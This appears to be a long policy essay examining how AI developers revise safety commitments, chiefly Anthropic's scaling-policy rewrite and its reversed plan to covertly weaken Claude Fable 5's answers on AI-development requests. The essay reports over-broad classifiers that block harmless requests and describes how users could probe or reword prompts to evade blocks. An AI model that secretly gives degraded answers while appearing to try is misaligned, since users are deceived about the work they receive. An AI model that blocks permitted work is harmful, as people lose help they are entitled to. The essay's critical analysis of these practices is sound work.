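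The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. In version 3.1, Anthropic explained that by doubling the rate of progress it meant progress in AI systems, not in researchers' productivity. By version 3.4, a model could reach the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. Anthropic added that the second test would not be met if other obstacles held the overall pace steady, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been.

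Anthropic explains that it wants to identify the point at which AI systems start to improve themselves at a dramatically increasing rate, and concedes that this point has been hard to define. But the same definition determines which models count as "highly capable". Anyone who wants to know when Anthropic has promised to delay a model must therefore follow changes to both the technical definition and the promise.

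### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. Staff had built better classifiers against requests for help with weapons because they needed to comply with it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was unclear. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

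Meanwhile, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need looked impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

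In the policy itself, Anthropic argued mainly that developers face a collective action problem, in which each would be better off if all held back but none gains by holding back alone. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit.

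Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, put more weight on the old rules' effects inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff who assessed a model therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that it had not crossed a threshold. He thinks rules work best when their goals are ambitious but achievable. He credits the ASL-3 rules with getting many teams to cooperate on protections that the company would not otherwise have built, but thinks the rules for higher levels were distorting its judgement.

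### What outsiders had been told

Karnofsky regards a large revision as normal for a new kind of policy, and says that he never saw a voluntary pause as a central aim. His account of his own view appears to be true, but other employees spoke differently. Some told Habryka that the RSP bound the company, and also said that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not, a commitment that Version 3.0 removed.

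The most useful evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes him at length. Thomas wrote that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement, included himself in the criticism, and accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety. Hubinger defends his own earlier remarks by saying that he was explaining where the policy set its limits, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky was surprised at how few critics could say who had promised them what, or which decisions they had based on those promises.

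That is reasonable to ask of someone who claims a personal loss, but it matters less to the general complaint because the strongest statements were public. Even in version 3.0, Anthropic described the old RSP as a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. That had not been strictly true since version 2, which made an exception for cases where competitors were careless. Outsiders can hardly be blamed for reading the policy as unconditional when Anthropic itself described it that way.

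thezvi does not argue that Anthropic should have kept to the policy simply because it had promised to. The newsletter gives the company credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rules, which is better than breaking them quietly or rewriting them just before a release. The complaint is that being right to abandon a promise does not cancel the price of having made it. One such price is that Anthropic's new commitments deserve less belief, and thezvi would prefer the company to speak of what it "intends" to do. Another is that a company forced to retreat because governments will not act should already have been calling loudly for them to act. GovAI, which is much more sympathetic to the change, likewise finds that Anthropic's efforts to obtain stronger regulation lag behind what its own argument requires.

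### How much the collective-action argument justifies

A pause by one company could well be useless, or even harmful, if careless competitors took over its customers and researchers. But Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen", and version 2 already had an exception for it. Anthropic could have waited until a careless competitor approached a threshold and then used the exception, admitting publicly that the risk had become too high. So the argument supports having an exception but doesn't explain why Anthropic should also give up the general rule.

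GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors fell short. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors do well or if it has a clear lead. This makes Anthropic more likely than before to carry on when evidence about competitors is poor, which will be most of the time. The argument for relaxing commitments to stay in the race also assumes that the developer will remain more careful than its rivals, and this becomes harder to believe with each precaution it gives up.

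Distorted incentives are a better reason for changing the rule early, and they are central to GovAI's defence of version 3.0. GovAI says Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment and rely on the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer more openness in return. GovAI, which had never thought a pause likely, first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to prefer the third option because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment that a company will not keep.

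This is persuasive up to a point, but the temptation that counts against the second option remains in the third. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may justify going ahead with a risky model partly by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous too. Having to publish the comparison and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps, but Anthropic still has the same reason to find that its own contribution is small. It could instead have kept the pause as its general rule and let an outside body decide when the exception applied. GovAI itself suggests that Anthropic could have made more commitments that do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability.

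None of this justifies the earlier impression of firmness. Anthropic already knew about the collective action problem in 2023, when it considered whether its competitors' conduct should excuse its own and wrote that it should not. It also expected the safeguards to be difficult and promised to save for a pause. Someone who foresees a difficulty when making a promise has a weak claim to be released when that difficulty arises. Anthropic has a better claim where it was surprised, as it was by the ambiguous test results and, to a lesser extent, by the political climate. These surprises could excuse changing the policy, but not letting people go on believing in the old one. Karnofsky began pressing for a new version in February 2025, and that May Anthropic was still introducing the RSP as a public commitment not to build dangerous models without safeguards.

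### Changed pledges at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has an exception much like the one in Anthropic's version 2. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework first published in December 2023, to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To use the exception, OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

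The last condition is stricter than anything in Anthropic's footnote, which did not limit how far Anthropic could reduce its safeguards. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic promised to press for regulation. Each company decides for itself whether its conditions are met. OpenAI stated its exception in the main text and in the accompanying announcement, so anyone who relied on the framework afterwards had fair warning.

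OpenAI handled an earlier pledge much less openly. In July 2023 it announced a team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it never received close to the promised share.

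The pledge's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence, because OpenAI did not specify how much the team would get in any one year and could continue the research elsewhere in the company. But it published no figures that would let anyone check, and it neither announced that it was withdrawing the pledge nor explained what had replaced it. Anthropic told people that a promise was over and took the criticism, while people who had relied on OpenAI's promise had to learn what happened to it from departing staff and journalists.

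A company can also change a commitment by reinterpreting it. In July 2023, Google and several other developers promised the White House that they would publish a report, including safety test results, with each significant new model they released to the public. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to paying subscribers, and a few days later to all users of its Gemini app. It did not publish a safety report until mid-April. Google said that the model was still experimental and that it had tested the model before release.

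Developers do need a way to try out unfinished products, and a three-week delay is minor compared with the loss of a pause commitment. But the pledge was meant to inform people about models the public could use, and millions could use this one. If the developer alone decides when a model stops being experimental, it can put off the report for as long as it likes without admitting that it has changed its promise.

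### What a fair change needs

People who rely on a commitment need notice of changes so that they can object or make other plans. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. According to Thomas in thezvi, staff had wide access to early discussion of such a policy in January 2025, and even more of them could see drafts for at least three months before its release. A company need not publish every internal debate, but once a draft that removes a central promise is circulating among its staff, it could easily publish the draft for comment. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 to publish changes before they took effect, but version 3.0 allows it to publish them on the same day.

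A developer should also give its reasons and say plainly what it is giving up. Anthropic explained itself at length, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the move away from pausing was the biggest change in the new version. The company's own announcement was less direct, describing a restructuring without using the word "pause". California's SB 53 makes part of this a legal duty. A large developer that materially changes the framework it maintains under that law must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic complies through a separate document, so its duty to explain changes to the RSP is mainly moral.

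A developer should keep the old text available, with a usable record of the differences. Anthropic does this fairly well, keeping past versions on its website and providing marked-up copies of several updates, though not of version 3.0. In its log, Anthropic describes that version only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable. A list showing what became of each old commitment would have been more useful, and GovAI ended up compiling much of one.

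Timing is the hardest requirement. A developer learns most about a rule just before it has to follow it, so a ban on late changes would keep some bad rules in force. One solution is to apply stricter rules immediately but looser rules only to models the developer has not yet begun to train. The developer would then still have to follow the old rule for the model that made it burdensome. A true emergency would need an exception, preferably with a government involved, as in the 2023 policy.

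By this standard, Anthropic should have applied the narrower security rules of May 2025 only to later models. Version 3.0 of the RSP partly meets the standard. Anthropic dropped the most demanding safeguards well before it needed them, but it removed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work when it could barely still say that its latest model fell below that threshold. Anthropic has accepted a weak form of the principle for its new roadmap but not for the RSP itself. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a roadmap goal simply because it cannot reach it.

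## Must a developer tell customers when it limits the model they are using?

Anthropic published each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so critics could read what they objected to. Customers have less protection when a developer changes the model itself, because the developer can make answers worse without changing any document customers read. In June 2026 Anthropic began making answers worse in this way for some users of Claude Fable 5, then announced within two days that it would stop.

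### A weaker answer without notice

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went on general sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic said in its launch post that classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model at about half the price, would answer those requests instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

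Anthropic described one more safeguard in the system card but not in the post. It has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026) quoted the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, as did Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Claude is a large language model (LLM), and the safeguard covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development". Anthropic's examples were pipelines for a model's first round of training, infrastructure for training on many machines at once, and AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well than it could, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

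Anthropic mentioned three possible methods. It could rewrite the prompt, the text that the model receives, before the model processed it. It could apply steering vectors, sets of numbers that shift a model's internal activity as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, extra training that adjusts only a small part of a model. With any of these, the customer would still get an answer from Fable 5 and would have no sign that anything was different. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The passage gave no figure for how much worse an affected answer would be.

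Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. The company's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a limit inside the product would also restrict people willing to break those terms. A developer could hold back its rivals' work openly, so whether it may do so is a separate question from whether it must tell customers.

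### The reversal

Critics found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that they included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it supported the suspicion that AI companies use safety to excuse monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined a model that would help with Alzheimer's research until the work involved AI.

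Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The company admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation, in which the company told users that they should have "visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

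Anthropic kept the limit but made it visible. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Opus model now takes over flagged requests in the apps, which display a notice of the switch and a label showing which model answered. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they decide what to do.

By default, the API refuses flagged requests. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, gives these refusals their own category, "frontier_llm". A company can set other Claude models to take over, and the response then names the model that answered and marks where it took over.

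The forbidden subjects still include training infrastructure and chip design, and Anthropic's help page also lists software for "certain non-standard chips". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Anthropic has a national-security reason for this, as it does not want Claude to help foreign adversaries get more out of their own chips. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

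Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June. In the changelog, the company says that it replaced the initial safeguards but does not mention that users could not have seen them. In a later section on the model's welfare, Anthropic describes the safeguards as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. The changelog would be more useful if it included the old wording, because readers can't judge the correction without knowing what Anthropic corrected.

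### The argument from evasion

Anthropic hid the limit because a hidden limit could be much narrower. If a developer tells users when it blocks a request, someone seeking forbidden help can reword the request until it gets through, learning a little more from each notice about exactly what the classifier blocks. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), comparing the notices to an oracle that anyone can consult. To compensate, the developer has to block many requests that only come close to being forbidden, most of them from innocent people. Anthropic also said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust and that it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly.

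Fable 5's other safeguards show how much a broad, visible block can hinder legitimate users. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless, and that this safety margin is larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The day after launch, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. In August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that the model was not yet usable for professional biology.

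The safeguards also affected ordinary programmers. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 practical coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts set off a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so the safeguards removed more than two-thirds of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8 on that test.

But Anthropic made those blocks broad largely because hacking and biological weapons are so dangerous, and they would probably have been fairly broad even if nobody could see them. The limit on AI development gives better evidence of what happens when a limit becomes visible. Anthropic warned in June that users might see more false positives. By September it listed "frontier_llm" among the categories where false positives were rarest, which suggests it could make the limit both visible and reasonably precise.

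That low false-positive rate doesn't measure how much legitimate machine-learning research the block stops. Biology is on the same list, although Anthropic intentionally blocks a large share of legitimate biology requests. A "false positive" there seems to mean a blocked request outside the area the classifier is supposed to cover, rather than any harmless request that it blocks.

The hidden limit was also less secret than the argument requires, since Anthropic had published its existence. A rival laboratory could give Fable 5 the same technical problems in plain and disguised wording and compare the results. If the full model solved 80% of them and the weakened one 50%, the laboratory would need roughly 40 attempts with each wording to tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards. It would notice a visible block on the first attempt. Secrecy makes probing slower and more expensive,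 but a well-funded developer can afford it and a doctoral student with one strange result probably can't, so the limit would have worked best on the people Anthropic had least reason to fear.

Anthropic has since found another way to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges for requests that its AI-development classifier blocks before the model produces any output. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens costs one cent, so ten thousand of them would cost $100. That would hardly deter a large company, though long requests cost far more. The charge is also somewhat unfair to an honest researcher, who pays without getting an answer, but the researcher at least knows this and can complain.

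Mowshowitz suggests instead removing offenders from Fable 5, banning them or admitting only approved users. He reports Anthropic's reply that its main targets were foreign adversaries, who can get around bans by opening new accounts. The argument that notices help people evade the limits is strongest for such adversaries, but Anthropic could still have sent delayed notices. If it told each customer a week later which requests it had limited, and refunded them, honest customers would know which work to redo and anyone probing the limits would learn much more slowly.

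### How far the doubt spreads

The limits affected an estimated 0.03% of requests to Fable 5, which was negligible for most customers. But that figure is an average over all users, including people who write emails and plan holidays. Anthropic aimed the limits at one line of work, so the share was probably higher among customers who do that work.

No public figure shows how much of Fable 5's traffic concerns AI development. If it were 1%, and all the limits fell on those requests, then the 0.03% of all requests that are limited would make up 3% of AI-development requests, or about one in 33. If the share were 0.3%, the limits would affect one in ten. A researcher who works on training infrastructure would run into them even more often.

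Even the 3% understates the effect, because models also fail for ordinary reasons. If every limited answer is noticeably poor, and Fable 5 also gives poor answers to one in ten of the other AI-development requests, then out of 1,000 requests, 30 would get poor answers because of Anthropic's limits and about 97 for ordinary reasons. A researcher who got a poor answer would face a nearly one-in-four chance that Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Since the researcher would have no way to find out, the ordinary failures would come under suspicion too.

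Mowshowitz objects to the hidden limit because it creates this kind of doubt. He accepts that it affected people's answers less than any other option that met Anthropic's requirements. But he argues that if the people behind 3% of requests worry about sabotage, this does far more harm than openly downgrading 0.3% of requests. He would prefer a visible limit even if it affected ten times as many people, since at worst they would get an answer from Opus 4.8. He also thinks that some critics overreacted and that the quick reversal largely settled the matter.

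Not knowing whether a model has been limited causes practical problems. Someone who receives subtly bad training code may spend weeks looking for the fault in their own data, whereas someone who knows that a classifier stopped their request can switch to another model the same day. Independent researchers who measure what models can do would not know whether they had tested Fable 5 or a weakened version of it. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field.

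Disclosure also matters because of price. Under the original rule, a limited answer still came from Fable 5, so the customer presumably paid the Fable 5 rate for work that Anthropic had deliberately made worse. When Anthropic openly switches to Opus, it charges the Opus rate. A customer might well accept a weaker answer at half the price, but can't make that choice without knowing about it.

### Refusals, trained reluctance and ordinary changes

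Lambert had no such objection to the cybersecurity and biology filters. He expected them to frustrate people, but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them and was at least being consistent. A refusal leaves customers free to rephrase, complain or go to a competitor. Anthropic makes the same distinction in Claude's constitution, where it asks the model to be open about declining a request and treats it as dishonest to pass off a watered-down answer as Claude's best. There seems to be little reason for the company to hold itself to a lower standard than its model.

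Mowshowitz objects that every AI company already weakens some answers invisibly. For instance, training makes models avoid sexual or violent material, and developers often don't know everything their training has suppressed. On this view, Anthropic only did more of what every AI company already does.

A hidden limit still differs from ordinary training in two ways. Training normally shapes the model that every customer gets, so customers can test it before buying, whereas a hidden limit switches on only for certain requests and may never appear in a trial. The developer also knows when it has switched on a limit and could tell customers, but it often can't tell which of a model's failures come from training. The technique matters less than these differences. If a developer trained a model to do bad work on one subject while appearing to try, it would owe customers the same notice as if it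 had used a steering vector.

Changes to a product can also make answers worse without any intention to do so. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had deteriorated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how differently the problem appeared to different people. The complaints were justified, as Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, noted. In its own account, also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced them to three changes:

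- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept forgetting why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told the model to keep its messages short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure of performance, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

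Goldman's claim that Anthropic rolled out such changes quietly is unfair in the case of the first, which Anthropic explained in a dialog box and users could undo. The second was a mistake, and the third had passed several weeks of testing. None of these was like deciding to give certain customers worse answers without telling them. A developer that finds such a problem should disclose it promptly and make amends. Anthropic published a detailed account and reset subscribers' usage limits.

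The episode does show how badly customers need notice. Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and its staff did not reproduce the problems in their own use or in tests. Finding the cause of the bug took more than a week. If a company has this much trouble recognising a decline in its own product, outsiders are unlikely to recognise one that it deliberately conceals.

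Anthropic also wrote in that account, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to make some answers worse. Anthropic had made the statement to reassure worried customers, so when its practice changed, it owed them an equally prominent correction, even though the statement was not strictly a promise and may have been true at the time.

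### Whether page 13 counts as telling customers

The original passage was on page 13 of a 319-page system card, soon after the table of contents, on the second page of the introduction and in a section on new safeguards. It was not buried within the document, although both Goldman and Quiroz-Gutierrez described it that way. A company determined to deceive everyone would have left the passage out, and critics could object within hours only because Anthropic had published it. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, especially compared with any developer that limits its model and publishes nothing.

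The launch post is harder to defend. Anthropic told readers that it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", but covered only the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, along with a new rule on keeping customers' data. It referred readers to the system card for its "wider suite of safeguards", but few people would expect to find another new one there. Anthropic also wrote that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Sessions under the hidden limit involved no fallback, so any affected customer who relied on that sentence would have been wrong about what they were getting. The post was misleading as an account of the product, though whether it was legally deceptive is a separate question.

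Putting the passage in the launch post would have solved only part of the problem, because a general notice does not tell customers which of their requests are limited. Such a notice is enough when a change affects everyone alike, or when customers can check whether it affects them, as with the reasoning setting in Claude Code. Even there, a dialog box inside the program did not prevent weeks of confusion. When a limit applies only to some requests, customers need to know which ones.

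### Rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI has faced similar complaints about switching models. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive or emotional ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. It had announced the plan earlier that month, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the chatbot would name the model in use if asked. Users could therefore find out if they suspected a switch and asked about it.

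The 2026 case concerned Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a paying subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different on the afternoon of 12 February. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, not the newer GPT-5.3-Codex they expected. OpenAI explains in *Cyber Safety* that it may reroute developers whose work involves security or appears to. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) found dozens of reports from people whose legitimate work had set off the classifier. After repeated flags, OpenAI may reroute everything an account sends until the user is approved through its trusted-access programme or the restriction ends.

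If the subscriber's account is right, OpenAI gave no notice when it mattered, and Anthropic later planned to give none either. OpenAI's customers were still somewhat better off, because the log showed which model had answered and anyone could look up what GPT-5.2 could do. Under Anthropic's original rule, the log would have shown the name Fable 5 whether the customer got the full model or the weakened one.

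Vaughan reported that by the end of April, Codex users saw a notice in the program when OpenAI rerouted them. Both companies thus came to accept much the same practice, at least for these safeguards. Neither has to publish its classifier's exact rule, because publishing it would help evaders far more than customers. A customer mainly needs to know that the developer has intervened, which model answered and roughly what kind of concern triggered the safeguard. Anthropic doesn't always identify the concern, since its API can return a refusal with no category or explanation when the request fits none of its named policy areas.

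## May a developer refuse to serve its competitors?

Anthropic still limits Claude's help with frontier model development, but since June 2026 it has told customers when it does so. A company that trains its own models can use Claude to write payroll software, but it can't get the strongest model's help with its training infrastructure. Companies can normally choose their customers, and few people think a business must supply firms that want to replace it. A safety-focused developer is a harder case because it may also believe its competitors are dangerous, and it gains commercially whenever it acts on that belief.

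### What the terms forbid

Developers state most of these restrictions in competing-use clauses, contract terms that forbid customers from using a model to build products that compete with the developer's own. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid business customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. The fuller text on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also forbids customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to do so.

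Anthropic's main rivals have narrower clauses. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes Google's ban on using its services "to develop models that compete with the Services" and OpenAI's ban on using its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

The difference matters to companies that train no models. Google's and OpenAI's clauses don't stop a start-up from building contract-review software on their models, even if they sell something similar. A start-up that builds on Claude may be in breach as soon as Anthropic enters its market. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, so some of its customers became competitors without changing what they did. Brookings points out that Anthropic could even treat Cursor, a coding app and one of its best customers, as a forbidden competitor to Claude Code.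 Anthropic had chosen not to, but a customer whose business depends on that choice has little security.

The rules for individual subscribers are even broader. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) extends the ban on developing competing products to training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this would stop a student from using Claude to help train a spam filter. Anthropic is very unlikely to enforce it that way, but a clause that covers so much harmless work in effect lets the company decide case by case who has broken it.

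In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a safety argument for restricting rivals, but the clause in its commercial terms that restricts them is older. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quoted the clause in August 2025, and an earlier edition of the terms used much the same wording. Many software companies have similar clauses for plainly commercial reasons. Anthropic may now have a safety reason for enforcing its clause, but that is unlikely to be why it wrote the clause.

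### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

Outsiders can't see a company's motives, but they can compare its stated reason with the rule it adopts. Four questions help:

1. Does the buyer pose the risk that the developer gives as its reason?
2. Does the rule follow that risk, or does it follow rivalry? If it follows risk, it should catch dangerous buyers that don't compete with the developer and spare careful ones that do.
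3. Does the developer accept a similar limit on itself?
4. Would a narrower rule work nearly as well?

A developer can do badly on all four questions without lying, since people often believe reasons that suit them. The questions also matter less when a developer openly gives a commercial reason, because nobody expects a commercial rule to depend on risk. Even then, a narrower rule might avoid restricting people who are not competitors.

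### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding app. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that Jared Kaplan said selling Claude to OpenAI would be odd and also cited a shortage of computing power. Neither is a safety reason. A shortage could have justified cutting back any heavy user, and Anthropic chose Windsurf because of who might soon own it. Saving scarce capacity for customers who are likely to stay is reasonable. Anthropic continued to supply Cursor, which competed with Claude Code too, so it does not seem to have acted simply to remove competitors to its own product.

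The way Anthropic did it is harder to defend. According to VentureBeat, Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice. Windsurf stopped offering Claude directly to free users, asked people to supply their own API keys and promoted Google's Gemini instead, before restoring access for paying users some weeks later. Much of the disruption fell on programmers who were not competing with anyone. OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and the rest of the business merged with Cognition, another coding company. Anthropic could have waited for a sale, or given Windsurf a month to make other arrangements.

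Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 1 August 2025. OpenAI's staff had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with their own models in coding, creative writing and the handling of dangerous subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had directly violated its terms by using its coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that comparing models is standard industry practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

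OpenAI was a competitor, so it posed the commercial risk that Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic also made an exception for safety evaluations and benchmarking (tests that compare models). This kind of narrower rule protects the public, because a company whose rivals cannot test its models loses some of its best-qualified critics. Crouse reports that OpenAI could use the exception, while The Decoder says that Anthropic did not make this clear.

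The exception is also difficult to apply, because a benchmark can show a competitor what to improve. An engineer might learn this by finding that Claude writes better database code than an unreleased GPT model. Anthropic needs the same freedom to test other companies' models. For the Fable 5 system card, it took most of its figures on those models from published results but ran some of the evaluations itself. Fairness here requires only that Anthropic let rivals test Claude as it tests their models.

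In January 2026, engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude no longer worked for them in Cursor. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. In the memo, quoted by Storyboard18, he wrote that xAI would "take a hit on productivity" but that the loss would force it to develop its own coding products and models. An executive at X, Musk's social network, suggested banning Anthropic from the site.

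Anthropic might have been able to argue that xAI in particular was careless. But by Wu's account, the policy covered every major competitor, however careful, so it was based on competition. That is acceptable for a commercial policy. Wu's memo also shows why refusing to serve competitors is an unreliable safety measure. A company that loses access to Claude may spend more on building a replacement and become another developer of advanced coding models.

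### Companies under Chinese ownership

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where it does not offer Claude, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Anthropic's main reason was security: it argued that governments in such countries can compel companies to share data or help their intelligence services, and that foreign subsidiaries face the same pressure. It also warned that these companies could use Claude to support military work, or to improve their own models through distillation and compete with American and allied firms.

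This rule matches the risk more closely than the bans on rivals do. It covers a Chinese-owned shipping company that will never train a model, but not a French AI laboratory that competes directly with Anthropic. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that gives up so many customers who are not competitors probably believes at least part of the reason it gives.

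The rule is still crude, because many of the excluded companies pose little danger themselves and Anthropic's case against them depends on what a government might one day make them do. Anthropic could instead investigate each buyer, or sell these companies only its weaker models. But a determined state could set up a harmless-looking subsidiary more cheaply than Anthropic could investigate it, and buyers can at least check in advance whether an ownership rule excludes them. Anthropic also weakened its case by listing competition with American firms among the dangers, since someone can accept that a hostile government might misuse Claude without accepting that American companies deserve protection from Chinese ones.

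### Third-party tools on flat-rate subscriptions

The dispute that affected the largest number of ordinary programmers was about price. Anthropic sells subscriptions of up to $200 a month that include Claude Code. OpenCode, a free alternative, let subscribers use their plans with it by sending Anthropic's servers signals that made it look like Claude Code. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, told users that such tools caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that people then blamed Claude. He admitted that the company had banned some accounts by mistake and said it was reversing those bans.

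Users suspected that the real reason was cost. Claude Code slows down heavy users, whereas another tool can run all night. VentureBeat quotes one user who estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. If that is right, a subscriber who used that much through OpenCode got at least $800 more in service than they paid for.

Shihipar's reason is probably true, but it explains only part of the rule. OpenCode could still connect to Claude through the API, where its bugs would confuse people just as much, but the price was different. So the rule doesn't closely match the stated risk. It doesn't closely match a policy of excluding rivals either, since a rival tool could continue as long as its users paid API rates.

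Anthropic does worse on whether its own tool faces a similar limit. Claude Code users still get the flat rate, so the makers of a competing tool must persuade programmers to pay perhaps five times as much for the same model. Anthropic could have avoided this by setting one token limit for every subscriber, whichever tool they used. OpenCode's creator soon announced that OpenAI would let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode, which suggests such an arrangement is workable.

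Anthropic has a good answer to the more general complaint. Nobody has a right to a subsidised price, Anthropic's terms already barred automated access without an API key, and the makers of a tool that disguises itself can hardly complain of unfair treatment. But Anthropic would have been more candid if it had told customers that it set the subscription price expecting limited use.

### The argument about less careful rivals

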